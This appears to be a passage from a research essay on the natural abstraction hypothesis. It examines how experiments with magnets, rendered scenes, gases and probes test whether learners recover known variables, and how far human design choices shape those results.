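Irreducibility resembles the redundancy condition for natural latents because it requires any two parts of an object to reveal something in common. It is weaker because it does not require each part to reveal everything about the object.

Rendered scenes satisfy the assumptions only approximately. A metal sphere in CLEVR reflects its neighbours, objects cast shadows on one another, and a pixel at the edge where one object partly hides another can depend on both. Even so, Brady and colleagues found that the closer existing methods came to being invertible and compositional, the better they identified objects. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) adds conditions under which an autoencoder also handles new combinations of familiar objects correctly.

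The theorem establishes which solution is correct for a learner that meets its conditions, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find that solution. On ClevrTex, training on pixels usually failed to find it.

### A car or its wheels

The spheres and cubes in CLEVR have no obvious parts, so it is clear how finely to divide a scene. This is less clear in ClevrTex, where a cube covered in brickwork also contains bricks. The cube is labeled as one object in the ground truth, so a slot that held a single brick would lower the score.

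In DINOSAUR, how an image is divided into objects depends partly on the number of slots and the type of decoder, both chosen by the experimenter. With more slots, the model tends to split objects into parts. One type of decoder tended to put similar things, such as several people, into the same slot, while a simpler type kept individuals apart. *QASA* (2026), a newer variant of Slot Attention, adapts the number of slots, so the experimenter doesn't have to fix it in advance.

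The natural abstraction hypothesis allows more than one correct level. A car and its wheels could both be natural abstractions, just as a phrase and its words were both planted variables in the artificial grammars. But the hypothesis predicts that learners will avoid arbitrary groupings, such as half a wheel together with part of the door. A scoring method that accepts only one division of the image cannot distinguish a learner that chose a different sensible level from one that chose at random. To test the prediction, an experimenter would need an answer key with several levels and have to check whether different learners' masks match any of them.

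A system can use motion to choose a level without asking a person. *Unsupervised Segmentation in Real-World Images via Spelke Object Inference* (Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2022) uses a definition from cognitive science, in which an object is physical stuff that moves together. Its network learns from motion which parts of a scene belong together, then applies this to still images. The network substantially outperformed earlier self-supervised methods on difficult synthetic scenes and real robotics images. Defining objects by shared motion is closer to Wentworth's definition than grouping by colour is, because knowing where one part of a rigid object has moved helps to predict where the rest will be.

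## What counts as recovering a known variable

Two standard scores ranked the same pair of image segmentations in opposite order, and the other experiments differ just as much in what they accept as recovery. To compare their tests, from weak to strong, suppose that four learners study Ising grids of 100 × 100 spins, and that the cold grids point up and down equally often:

- The plain learner outputs the magnetization m.
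- The cube learner outputs m³.
- The mixture learner outputs two numbers, m + e and m − e, where e is the energy and both m and e are on scales that give them an average of 0 and a variance of 1.
- The corner learner outputs the single spin in the top left corner.

The corner spin works as a proxy for m only at low temperatures. All grid sites are alike, so the correlation between any spin and m equals the root-mean-square of m, which is 0.98 at T = 1.6 and about 0.01 when the grid is very hot.

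### Prediction and correlation

A learner that predicts well must have kept the information the task needs, but its predictions don't show what form that information takes. At T = 1.6, the corner spin matches the overall direction 99% of the time, so the corner learner predicts the direction of a distant patch almost as well as the plain learner. A network that stores all 10,000 spins does too. In a real example, the transformer trained on planetary orbits predicted next positions almost perfectly but predicted forces poorly.

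Testing for correlation with the known variable rules out unrelated outputs, but the corner learner still passes if all the test grids are cold. Correlation also underrates the cube learner. If m is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the correlation between m and m³ is 0.92, even though each determines the other exactly. Their rank correlation is 1, which is why Lu and colleagues used rank correlations for conserved quantities.

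### Probes and their controls

A probe can find a variable that is spread over many activations, and its failure suggests that the variable is missing or hard to read. For magnetization, m, success is weak evidence that the network learned the variable, because m is a weighted sum of the raw spins. A linear probe will read m perfectly from a network that only copies its input, and from a wide enough layer of random weights. Experimenters therefore need to run the same probe on an untrained network for comparison.

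Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced another check. They studied ELMo, a language model from 2018 that turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on its context, and trained probes to read each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag from the same set of 45 and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

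| Network layer | Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Trained, first layer | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Trained, first layer | One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Trained, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

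The large nonlinear probe could memorise almost any set of tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the most common way to constrain such probes, did not reliably help.

The last two rows show why one control is not enough. The untrained network came within 0.3 points of the trained second layer, but probes on the untrained network were also much better at memorising random tags, so they probably relied more on recognising individual words. Without the random-tag control, the small gap would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

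Selectivity also has a weakness, because a representation that clearly identifies each word makes random tags easy to learn. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) got 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study. Another test in the study suggested the opposite. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes.

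A control has to account for the simpler cue that a probe might use instead of the variable. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the probes predict which of a language model's intermediate states will lead it to the right answer. Early states lead to the right answer more often, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. One control therefore shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the true labels than on the shuffled ones.

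The same idea would work for a magnet. The size of m falls as the grid warms, so a probe for |m| might be reading only the temperature. Shuffling |m| among grids at the same temperature would expose this, because such a probe would do equally well on the shuffled values.

### Recovery up to a permitted relabelling

When a learner outputs several variables, the experimenter has to decide which differences from the answer key are harmless. Reordering and rescaling nearly always are. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) allows exactly these. One computes the absolute correlation between every known variable zᵢ and every learned variable ẑⱼ, pairs them one to one so that the total is as high as possible, and takes the average over the d pairs:

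MCC = (1/d) Σᵢ |corr(zᵢ, ẑ_π(i))|,

where π is the best pairing. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) sets out this score alongside a more lenient one, the R² of a linear regression from the learned variables to the known ones. The mixture learner shows the difference. Its R² is a perfect 1, because half the sum of its outputs is m and half their difference is e. Its MCC is only 0.71. Flipping every spin reverses m and leaves e unchanged, so m and e are uncorrelated, and each output has a correlation of 1/√2 with each of them.

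Learned variables can therefore be completely mixed and still have an MCC of 0.71. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) shows that the score rises further when the known variables are positively correlated, even though the learned variables are just as mixed. Suppose a learned variable equals one known variable plus half of another, both with variance 1. Its correlation with the first is 0.89 if the two known variables are uncorrelated and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9. Over a range of temperatures, |m| and the energy with its sign reversed are strongly positively correlated.

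Researchers call a representation disentangled if each of its variables follows only one of the factors that generated the data. One score for this is the mutual information gap. For each of K known factors, one finds the two learned variables that share the most information with it, subtracts the smaller amount from the larger, and divides by the factor's own entropy H:

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(zₖ; best) − I(zₖ; second best)] / H(zₖ).

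Cubing a variable does not change its mutual information with anything, so it does not lower the cube learner's score. The mixture learner scores 0 because m + e and m − e contain equal information about m and equal information about e. But a learner that stored pure m twice would also have a gap of 0 for m, so a low score does not prove mixing.

### Why independence does not fix the axes

Both scores assume that the data have one correct set of variables. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that independence alone cannot determine that set. For any two or more independent latent variables z with a smooth enough distribution, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, while every component of f(z) depends on every component of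 z. A program that starts from f(z) can produce exactly the same data as one that starts from z. A learner cannot determine from the data alone which program ran, and if it separates the variables of one program, it mixes those of the other.

Two independent bell curves show how this works. The joint density of z₁ and z₂ is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating the axes by 45° gives

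z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and z₂′ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2,

which are again two independent bell curves. For other distributions, the proof first converts each variable to its percentile and the percentile to a bell curve. It then rotates the result and reverses the conversions.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, so particular methods could still succeed on particular data. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models on seven collections of simple images. They used six variants of the variational autoencoder, each with six strengths of its extra penalty and 50 random starts. The method explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random start accounted for the remaining 41%.

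They also found no way to recognise a good run without labels. The settings that scored best on one metric and dataset did at least as well as a random choice 80.7% of the time when only the random seed changed. This fell to 54.9% when the metric and dataset could change too.

This counts somewhat against the natural abstraction hypothesis, because these runs had the same data and often the same objective but did not reliably arrive at the same axes. However, all six methods rewarded little beyond reconstruction and independence. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem does not account for any structure real data may have, and that this structure may lead some models to the right variables.

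### What identifiability results assume instead

Later work avoids the theorem by assuming such structure. Locatello and colleagues suggested using changes over time, information about which samples belong together, or interaction with the world. Changes over time help whenever the variables change at different speeds. Suppose z₁ has a correlation of 0.9 between one video frame and the next, and z₂ has 0.1. The rotated variables are still independent within a frame, but z₁′ has a correlation of (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.4 with z₂′ in the next frame, so a learner that requires independence across frames can reject them. If both variables change at the same speed, this correlation is zero and the learner again can't tell the rotated variables from the true ones.

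Brady and colleagues assumed that each pixel responds to only one object. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) uses both sparse links between variables and noise that depends on the latent variables, and tests its method with each one removed.

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) looks for a causal abstraction, a high-level model that correctly predicts the effects of changing the low-level variables. It assumes that a few hidden factors transmit all the influence among the low-level variables. Each factor must also have two "anchors", one low-level variable that affects only that factor and another that only that factor affects. The anchors make the network of links unique apart from the order of the factors. If each factor is also a weighted sum of low-level variables, its values are unique apart from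 scale and a constant shift. Without such a restriction, any one-to-one relabelling of a factor fits equally well, so the cube learner would count as correct.

On simulated systems that satisfied the assumptions, with at least one set of links linear, the average MCC was 0.83. As a baseline, Saulus and colleagues randomly rotated the true factors and scored the result. In one setting, with 16 variables and three factors, the learned factors scored 0.73 and the rotated ones 0.68, so the method had hardly identified the axes. In another, with 64 variables and six factors, the learned factors scored 0.93 and the rotated ones 0.69.

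Saulus and colleagues then trained five small networks to decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6, and extracted three factors from each network's 96 activations. They compared these factors with the concepts a person would use, divisibility by 2 and by 3, and with negative controls, divisibility by unrelated primes such as 5, 7 and 11. On a measure that also detects nonlinear relationships, the factors scored 0.72 on average for the relevant concepts and 0.07 for the controls.

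But the controls are too easy. A factor that merely copied the network's final answer would have a correlation of 0.45 with divisibility by 2 and 0.63 with divisibility by 3, but almost no correlation with divisibility by 5. One factor's correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2 is better evidence, because it is well above what copying the answer would give. The evidence for divisibility by 3 was much weaker, perhaps because the networks solve the task in some other way.

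### Changing the variable

A network can contain a variable without using it, as some networks in *The Objective Decides* did with energy. To test whether a network uses a variable, researchers can intervene by changing its internal value and checking whether the output changes as it should, as was done with a network's representation of the discs in Othello. Saulus and colleagues left this test to future work.

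The corner learner passes even this test on cold grids. Reversing its internal value reverses its prediction for a distant patch, as it would if that value were m. Editing activations shows which internal quantity a network uses, but not what that quantity corresponds to in the world. In a simulation, the experimenter can test this by editing the world as well. Flipping only the corner spin changes m by 0.0002 but completely reverses the corner learner's output.

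Negative results also need careful interpretation. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting a single direction from the activations does not test whether the network needs a variable. The network may hold the same information in other directions, which a newly trained probe could find.

### Invariance and certification

Freeborn distinguishes prediction, discovery and certification. Prediction is accuracy on new cases. Discovery means producing a candidate for a high-level physical variable. Certification means having good reason to believe that the candidate's relationship to the system's behaviour would hold under every change that ought not to matter. A classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background predicts well on photographs like those it learned from, but fails on a wolf photographed indoors. More photographs from the same source would not reveal the problem.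 The list of changes that ought not to matter must also come from a source independent of the tests, since otherwise one could explain away any failure by saying that the change mattered.

Freeborn argues that the coarse-graining that Koch-Janusz and Ringel's network learned for the Ising model can be certified on three grounds. Renormalization theory specifies in advance which changes are irrelevant near the critical point. The theorem by Gordon and colleagues explains why the training objective should favour the right quantities. The method also reproduced known values in the Ising and dimer models. None of these grounds requires recognising the learned rule as a majority vote.

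His contrasting case is softness, a learned variable for liquids that are turning into glass. Physicists described each particle's surroundings by a list of numbers F and trained a classifier to separate particles about to move from those that stay put. Softness is the classifier's output,

S = w · F − b,

where w and b are fitted weights. In simulations, about 90% of the particles on the verge of moving had positive softness. The energy barrier that a particle seems to face also varies roughly in a straight line with S. But nobody has identified S with a known physical property, and physicists have no agreed theory of which changes in material, density or preparation should leave the relationship intact.

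Freeborn also cites a test on a solvable model with a known barrier. With realistic amounts of data, the procedure predicted accurately but consistently underestimated the barrier. He concludes that softness is not yet certified, though this does not make it a mere proxy.

Requiring a list of irrelevant changes is sensible, but so far we can probably write one only for variables in well-understood systems. Whether a learner passes also depends on the exact claim. If the claim is that an output equals the average spin, temperature should not matter, and the corner learner fails. If the claim is instead that the output contains the information that fades most slowly with distance, even the corner spin passes, because at the critical temperature its correlation with distant spins fades at the same rate as the magnetization's. The mixture learner also passes, because the energy in its outputs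 fades much faster with distance than the magnetization.

### Translation between two models

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees that Alice's natural latent is a function of Bob's mediating latent, provided that the two make the same predictions and divide the system into the same parts. Applying it doesn't require knowing the correct variable in advance. If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent is a function of the other. For example, in a magnet at a known low temperature, the overall direction of magnetization is approximately natural over two distant patches, so any latent Bob uses to explain the correlation between them must reveal that direction.

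The guarantee holds approximately when the errors are small. With two parts, Alice's uncertainty about a redundant variable, given a latent that mediates between them, is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Suppose somebody flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The batches are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is 0. Seeing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, so the redundancy error is 0.058 bits. The theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side that was.

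In terms of the earlier tests, this is recovery up to any one-to-one relabelling. Recovering m³ instead of m therefore counts, and there is no guarantee that a linear probe could read the variable. The rotation problem also remains when the same two parts reveal two quantities, because only the pair of quantities is then natural, and any one-to-one scrambling of that pair is equally good. A finer division can separate the quantities. For example, if one connects patches 1 and 2 and the other connects patches 3 and 4, each pair of patches picks out its own quantity. Information about location can therefore separate quantities, as information about time can.

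### One learner or many

Convergence means agreement among learners, so one learner passing every test would not establish it. Two outputs that each have a correlation of 0.8 with m can have a correlation as low as 0.28 with each other, so experimenters need to compare the learners directly. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) describes how to do this with the MCC when the true variables are unknown, by matching the variables from two random starts. Agreement between random starts is weaker evidence than agreement between different designs and objectives, because copies of one design could all make the same mistake.

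*How are linear representations learned?* calculates how the details of training affect what a probe will find in networks that learn two yes-or-no concepts, such as shape and colour. The direction from "circle" to "square" in the activations can differ between red and blue objects, and the alignment α is the cosine of the angle between these two directions. The higher α is, the better a shape probe trained on red objects works on blue ones. In a magnet, a low α would mean that a probe for "up" trained on cold grids works poorly on warm ones.

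For a linear network with one hidden layer, the alignment at the end of training is

α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)),

where νₓ and ν_y measure how strongly the inputs and the training targets depend on particular combinations of shape and colour, relative to shape alone. The initial weights do not appear in the formula, which is encouraging for convergence. But they affect the path. In typical cases, α overshoots its final value, and smaller initial weights bring the peak closer to 1 and keep α there for longer. Two networks that would eventually agree can therefore look different when the experimenter stops training.

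Depth changes the final alignment. If the inputs have an alignment of 0 and the targets have one of 0.92, the last hidden layer ends at 0.66 in a network with one hidden layer and at 0.85 in a network with four. Small image networks, each trained from 20 random starts, showed the predicted effects of initial weights and depth. A convergence experiment should therefore vary initial weights, depth and length of training.

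The table compares the main experiments by these standards. "Untested" means that the experiments covered here did not include the test.

| Case | Standards met | Failed or untested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random Gaussian network | None, because there was no learner | All |
| Magnets, reconstruction | Correlation; magnetization recovered up to scale | Intervention untested; networks missed the vortices of the XY model |
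| Magnets, distant information | Majority rule recovered; invariance, by Freeborn's argument | Intervention untested |
| Pendulums and oscillators | Correlation; energy recovered up to relabelling | Some networks contained energy without using it |
| Gas with a piston | Correlation with entropy; little effect of microscopic detail | Scale differed with the number of particles |
| Cellular automata, causal states | Domains recovered up to relabelling | Match for particles judged only by eye |
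| Game of Life networks | Prediction | Probes for gliders untested |
| Hidden Markov processes | Probe; intervention in large language models | Invariance untested |
| Othello | Prediction, probe and intervention | Inconsistent generalisation from few labels |
| Planetary orbits, original transformer | Prediction | Failed to generalise by force |
| Artificial grammars | Prediction and probe; little effect of swapping synonyms | Editing of internal nodes untested |
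| Rendered scenes | Agreement with object masks in plain scenes | Invariance failed when objects had textures |

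## Do worlds built by people test naturalness or the builders' own concepts

All of these tests compare a learner with an answer key, and people chose nearly everything on both sides of the comparison. A reader of Wentworth's 2021 progress report put the problem to him directly. If the same person creates both the simulated environment and the system that perceives it, how could anyone tell whether human-like structures in the output come from the world or from that person? The reader added that even the mathematics is a system that people optimised for their own use. Spelled out, the objection is:

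1. People choose which world to simulate, and they tend to choose worlds they already understand.
2. People choose which of its many macrovariables goes into the answer key.
3. People choose the input format, such as a grid of spins or an image.
4. People design the learner, its training objective and the test for recovery.
5. Any of these choices can make the chosen variable easier to find than its rivals.
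6. A match may therefore show only that several human choices agree with one another.

The experiments support premise 5. Slot Attention has interchangeable objects built into its design, and the convolutional networks that did best on artificial grammars had filters shaped like the grammar's tree.

### The reply from physics

Wentworth told the reader that these were the right questions, and answered that most of the key ideas in his approach do not involve an observer. Information at a distance, he argued, is a property of the universe, like the conservation of energy. Although somebody has to write the equations down, energy is conserved even in places that nobody will ever see. Aliens who did physics in a radically different way would still have to account for energy conservation, at least implicitly, to make correct predictions. The 2025 update to *The Plan* makes the same point about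 a gas, whose energy, particle count and volume summarise all the usable information about its later motion for any observer, whether human, alien or superintelligent.

Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why a more capable predictor would not simply find something better. Suppose somebody has to predict the velocity of particle number 57 in a box of ideal gas a long time from now. A being with precise enough knowledge of the starting state and enough computing power could calculate it. Everyone else, superintelligences included, can do no better than the Maxwell-Boltzmann distribution,

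P(v) ∝ exp(−mv²/2kT),

where m is the particle's mass and k a constant of nature. The only free number is the temperature T, which follows from the average energy per particle. Soares stresses that there is nothing in between. A slightly cleverer predictor does not discover a "double-energy" that improves the forecast a little. In the box of bouncing balls, where each collision multiplies an error by about ten, measuring the start a trillion times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 12 collisions.

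For gases, this is a convincing answer to premise 2, because the answer key does not depend on who wrote it. It answers premise 1 less well. Soares himself doubts that the argument extends far beyond such well-behaved cases. No physical law conserves windows, for example, and defining a window by what one could infer about it from other windows looks circular to him. He guesses that a definition loose enough to include windows will admit very many natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and objectives will determine which ones it uses. Simulated gases and magnets may therefore be the worlds where the hypothesis is most likely to hold.

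Even in a simulated gas, the builder also has some control over which variables count as correct. Mutual information depends on a probability distribution, and the builder decides what varies. Across many boxes at different temperatures, two distant chunks of gas share information about temperature. If every box is at exactly 300 kelvin, temperature is constant and carries no information. So although the laws of the simulated world determine which quantities could persist, a learner has no reason to represent one that the builder holds constant across the data set.

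### Who divides the world into parts?

Information at a distance also needs regions that are distant from one another. Without them, no summary is better than any other. For example, in a world with only four microstates, there are three ways to split the states into two pairs. If the states are equally likely and the rule is reversible, each split perfectly predicts one of the three splits at the next step and gives no information about the other two. All three are therefore equally useful until somebody says which later questions matter. A critic of observer-independent abstractions has argued more generally that a natural variable can't be defined as one that predicts many others, because every variable predicts equally many.

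Suppose the four states are the settings of two cells, left and right, each on or off. Two of the splits are "left cell on" and "right cell on". The third is "both cells the same", which nobody can determine by looking at only one cell. If only questions about single cells count, the first two splits win the tie. So Wentworth's case relies heavily on locality, the fact that things directly affect only what is near them. The theorem on natural latents relies on it too, since Wentworth and Lorell assume the two agents agree on some way to break their observations into parts.

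Wentworth thinks that this division comes from the world itself. In his reply to *Natural Abstractions*, he wrote that the local and causal structure of the universe gives a very strong preferred way to slice it up. He argued that it would make no sense to use variables that mix the states of five far-apart patches of spacetime, and that an agent's senses would not provide such mixtures. He accepts that each patch can be described in many ways, but this freedom is harmless because re-encoding a patch without loss does not change how much information it shares with other patches.

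Erik Jenner, one of the critics he was answering, was not persuaded. He thought it reasonable to describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's position relative to it, as physicists routinely do. In a thrown stone, the position of any single atom gives the stone's position to within the stone's width, so the stone's position meets the redundancy condition. But in Jenner's description, only the centre of mass contains the stone's position, and the relative positions give no information about it. The stone's position therefore no longer counts as a natural latent, even though it matters most for where the stone lands.

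Wentworth could answer that a relative position is not local, because it depends on every atom in the stone. Jenner's second doubt applies to this kind of restriction, because many small local changes can add up to a global one. For example, in a row of variables x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, one can replace x₂ with x₁ + x₂, then x₃ with the new x₂ plus x₃, and continue along the row. Each step involves only two neighbours and is easy to undo, yet the last variable ends up as the sum of the whole row. A rule that allows only local changes of description must therefore also limit how many one may make in succession, and nobody has said what the limit should be.

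Physicists have studied a version of this question in quantum mechanics, with more definite results. A quantum system's energy levels do not depend on how anyone describes it, but its division into parts seems to. In *Locality from the Spectrum*, Cotler, Penington and Ranard (2017) argue that if a local description exists, the energy levels alone almost always determine the local parts and how they interact. A rough count makes this plausible. Twenty two-state particles have more than a million energy levels, but about 1,800 numbers can specify any set of interactions between pairs of them. A second, unrelated set of parts is therefore very unlikely to produce the same levels.

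Such coincidences do exist. In what physicists call a duality, two systems with very different local parts have the same energy levels. *Wave packets from the spectrum* (2026) adds two limits: most conceivable quantum systems have no exact local description, and even when only a few parts interact at a time, those parts need not be arranged in a low-dimensional space. *3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure* (2021) makes a more basic criticism. It accepts the uniqueness result but points out that the result holds only up to an equivalence, and argues that any structure derived this way is either not unique or not physically relevant.

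Overall, this favours Wentworth on whether dynamics can single out a division into parts. It does not directly help a learner, because no learner receives a complete list of energy levels. It also does not rule out Jenner's coordinates, which remain useful even if they are not local.

### Senses, tasks and make-up

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when two systems share concepts, it is almost entirely because the systems are similar. If two systems are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera, only the first will form the concept "blue". In the essay's pixel game, a program with plenty of memory can store a separate instruction for each of the 36 squares and never form the concept "top half", but a program under pressure to be short probably will form it. Honeybees respond to a dance that indicates flowers at a certain distance, but people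 needed years of study to understand the dance because they had no use for it. The author offers, half in jest, to construct a system that lacks any given natural abstraction someone proposes.

Wentworth does not dispute most of these cases. He expects narrow or weak systems to use only some of the available abstractions. He has also conceded more than his remarks about energy suggest. In a published conversation, another researcher asked about somebody who cares only about the exact position of one gas particle. Wentworth replied that pressure, temperature and volume are still the best available summary, because chaos makes everything else impossible to determine from measurements with finite precision. If somebody wanted only the tenth significant digit of that position, no summary or abstraction would help. He then agreed that observers who can distinguish different things may have different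 natural abstractions.

He answers that general intelligence reduces the difference. He compares life to a board game whose players learn the winning conditions only late in the game. Until then, they do well to gather resources, information and general-purpose tools, which are much the same whatever the winning conditions turn out to be. A generally intelligent agent also builds instruments, such as thermal cameras, that extend what it can distinguish, so its starting senses and goals matter less and less.

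Part of this disagreement is about the word "natural". The essay applies it to concepts that systems adopt by default, and Wentworth to concepts that any sufficiently general system would find efficient and accurate, even if a particular system never needs them. Under both views, the black-and-white camera would yield no concept of blue. The substantive disagreement is about capable, general learners with different goals. Wentworth expects their concepts to overlap heavily, whereas according to the essay their concepts would depend on their goals. The essay also reports a suggestion by the researcher Alex Altair that small changes in goals might change a system's concepts only slightly, and that a large change in concepts might require exponentially different goals. This could make the question measurable.

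A commenter proposed putting both pixel players on the same board. One wants a black top half and a white bottom half, and the other wants a white rim and a black centre, so their goals conflict on 18 of the 36 squares. Each player would need the other's categories to predict what happens to those squares, so the commenter expects both to learn all four categories. If they did, it would show that a shared environment can spread concepts between agents with different goals. But those concepts would have entered the environment through the players' goals, which is not what people usually mean by a concept that nature supplies.

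### Useful or unique?

John Maxwell, who commented on Wentworth's original plan, split the hypothesis differently. The "useful abstraction hypothesis" is that good low-dimensional summaries exist. The "unique abstraction hypothesis" is that each phenomenon has only one natural summary, so people and machines end up with the same one. Maxwell accepted the first but doubted the second, because languages, cultures and academic fields use different abstractions even though people have nearly identical brains, and one science can have competing schools of thought about the same phenomenon. He was still optimistic about the research because a machine with a wide enough collection of useful abstractions would probably include the human ones.

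Wentworth replied that the set of natural abstractions is roughly discrete, and that values and circumstances affect only which of them a mind uses. He compared the set to a scatter plot with six clusters of points in two rows of three. One method might find all six clusters, another the two rows, and another the three columns. Different methods will place the cluster boundaries slightly differently, but no sensible method will produce a grouping halfway between two rows and three columns.

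Simulated worlds can test this difference, and the results so far fit poorly with Wentworth's view. Different training runs on the dimer model returned different mixtures of the same two slopes, and different runs on the same double pendulum returned different variables. *Natural Abstractions* notes that no existing theoretical result shows that abstractions are discrete either, because the mathematics defines only the whole body of redundant information, not the separate concepts within it. A defender can say that the runs agreed on the information and differed only in its coordinates. But this gives up the claim that speed and temperature are natural while their mixtures are not, unless something else, such as locality, determines which coordinates to use.

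Another commenter's example shows how much coordinates can matter to people. Traditional navigators in the Caroline Islands, in Micronesia, imagine a third island off to the side of the route and follow how its direction shifts against the stars. Western anthropologists had great difficulty understanding this, and some took the third island for an emergency refuge. The navigators had just as much trouble with the bird's-eye view of a Western map. Yet the two methods can contain the same information. If the route is 200 km long and the reference island lies 50 km to the side of its midpoint, the island's direction moves from 63° ahead of sideways at the start to 63° behind at the end, and each direction in between corresponds to exactly one distance travelled. The two groups share an abstraction by the standard of the theorem on natural latents, but if sharing one requires understanding each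 other, they did not share one until somebody worked out the translation.

### From planted variables to surprises

The circularity objection is stronger against some experiments than others. A match supports the hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than it would be from human choices alone.

When people plant the variables in a simulated world, their choices alone could easily explain why the variables a learner recovers match human concepts. In CLEVR, people chose to represent scenes as lists of objects, wrote a program that generates each scene from such a list, and scored learners on whether they recover it. Slot Attention's success on CLEVR therefore mainly shows that a method designed for objects can learn the planted objects. Random grammars weaken this objection somewhat because their synonyms are drawn at random, although people still chose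 the tree structure.

Emergent variables test naturalness better because the builder writes only the low-level rule. A builder cannot make magnetization persist in a hot magnet by listing it in the answer key. But people still choose the rule. Physicists often simulate the Ising model because it has an interesting phase transition, and John Conway tried many rules before he settled on the Game of Life. A rule chosen this way is likely to have high-level behaviour that people can recognise.

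The objection is weakest where the learner's output surprised the experimenter, because the answer could not have come from the experimenter's expectations. Wang did not know in advance which structure factor would mark the transition in his half-filled grid, and Liu, Madhavan and Tegmark expected two conserved quantities where their program correctly found three. In Othello, the experimenters first tried "black" and "white", which failed, and the network's own "mine" and "yours" then worked. The dimer height field is an intermediate case, because physicists already knew it but did not give it to the learner.

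Even these cases depended on human interpretation. Wang squared his four components himself because the plots reminded him of circles. Researchers also find it easier to report a surprising variable once they can say what it is. The double pendulum's unidentified variables are a rare published exception, and nobody knows how many similar results went unreported. If people recognise only variables that resemble their own concepts, the published results will make learners' variables seem closer to human concepts than they are.

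### Designs that limit the builder's influence

One remedy is to test a whole class of worlds, or a random sample of it, instead of choosing worlds individually. An experimenter could use all 256 elementary cellular automata. There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, rules of the same general form as the Game of Life, in which a cell's next state depends on its own state and the number of live neighbours, which is enough for a large random sample. The experimenter would have to report every rule drawn, including the uninteresting ones. This deals with most of premise 1, but people still choose the class. If the class is so broad that most of its members have no local structure, as with quantum systems drawn at random, there may be almost nothing to recover.

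Random worlds need answer keys that don't depend on people recognising the variables, and theorems can provide them. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent between two parts exists only if the parts are independent given a deterministic constraint, which is a quantity that can be computed from either part alone. Suppose X₁ and X₂ each take values from 1 to 4, and the only pairs that occur, all equally often, have both values in {1, 2} or both in {3, 4}. A program can link all values that occur together, find that they form two groups, and check that the parts are independent within each group. The natural latent is the group, whether or not it has a name. If 1% of pairs broke the pattern, all the values would become linked and the exact latent would vanish. The group that one part falls in would still be a good approximate latent, with about 0.08 bits of uncertainty for someone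 who sees only the other part. Computing answer keys this way removes most of the force of premise 2. But the experimenter still has to choose X₁ and X₂, which brings back the dispute between Wentworth and Jenner, and the calculation is feasible only for small or special systems.

Decoys test whether a learner prefers what people notice. In the box of balls, the program could paint bright stripes on half the balls and reassign the stripes at random every second. The number of striped balls on the left would be obvious to a person but useless for predicting anything a minute later. Koch-Janusz and Ringel's extra spin pairs worked similarly, and the network trained on distant information ignored them. Including a variable that predicts well but is hard for people to see, like the hidden checkerboard in rule 18, would be just as useful. A learner that passed both tests would be selecting variables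 by how well they predict, not how easily people see them. However, decoys cannot show why a learner chose one of two equally useful variables over the other.

Scrambling the inputs addresses premise 3. The mildest version shuffles the sites of a magnet in the same way in every sample. Wang's principal component analysis would return the same magnetization, since it doesn't use information about which sites are neighbours. A convolutional network would lose its main advantage, because it relies on neighbouring sites being adjacent in the input. The neighbours can still be recovered from the data. At the critical temperature, the correlation is about 0.71 between adjacent spins and 0.64 between diagonal ones, so roughly 10,000 independent grids would be enough to tell nearly all such pairs apart. Locality is therefore present in the magnet's behaviour and not just in the file format, which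 supports Wentworth's view of it.

Results under stronger scrambling depend on the transformation and the learner. If the experimenter replaces the spins with random weighted sums of all the spins, chosen to preserve distances, principal component analysis still finds the magnetization. A method that compares distant regions fails, because each input now mixes spins from the whole grid. If the experimenter encrypts the grid, every practical learner fails, even though no information is lost. Someone has to decide how much scrambling a natural variable should survive, which is again a judgement about which descriptions are reasonable.

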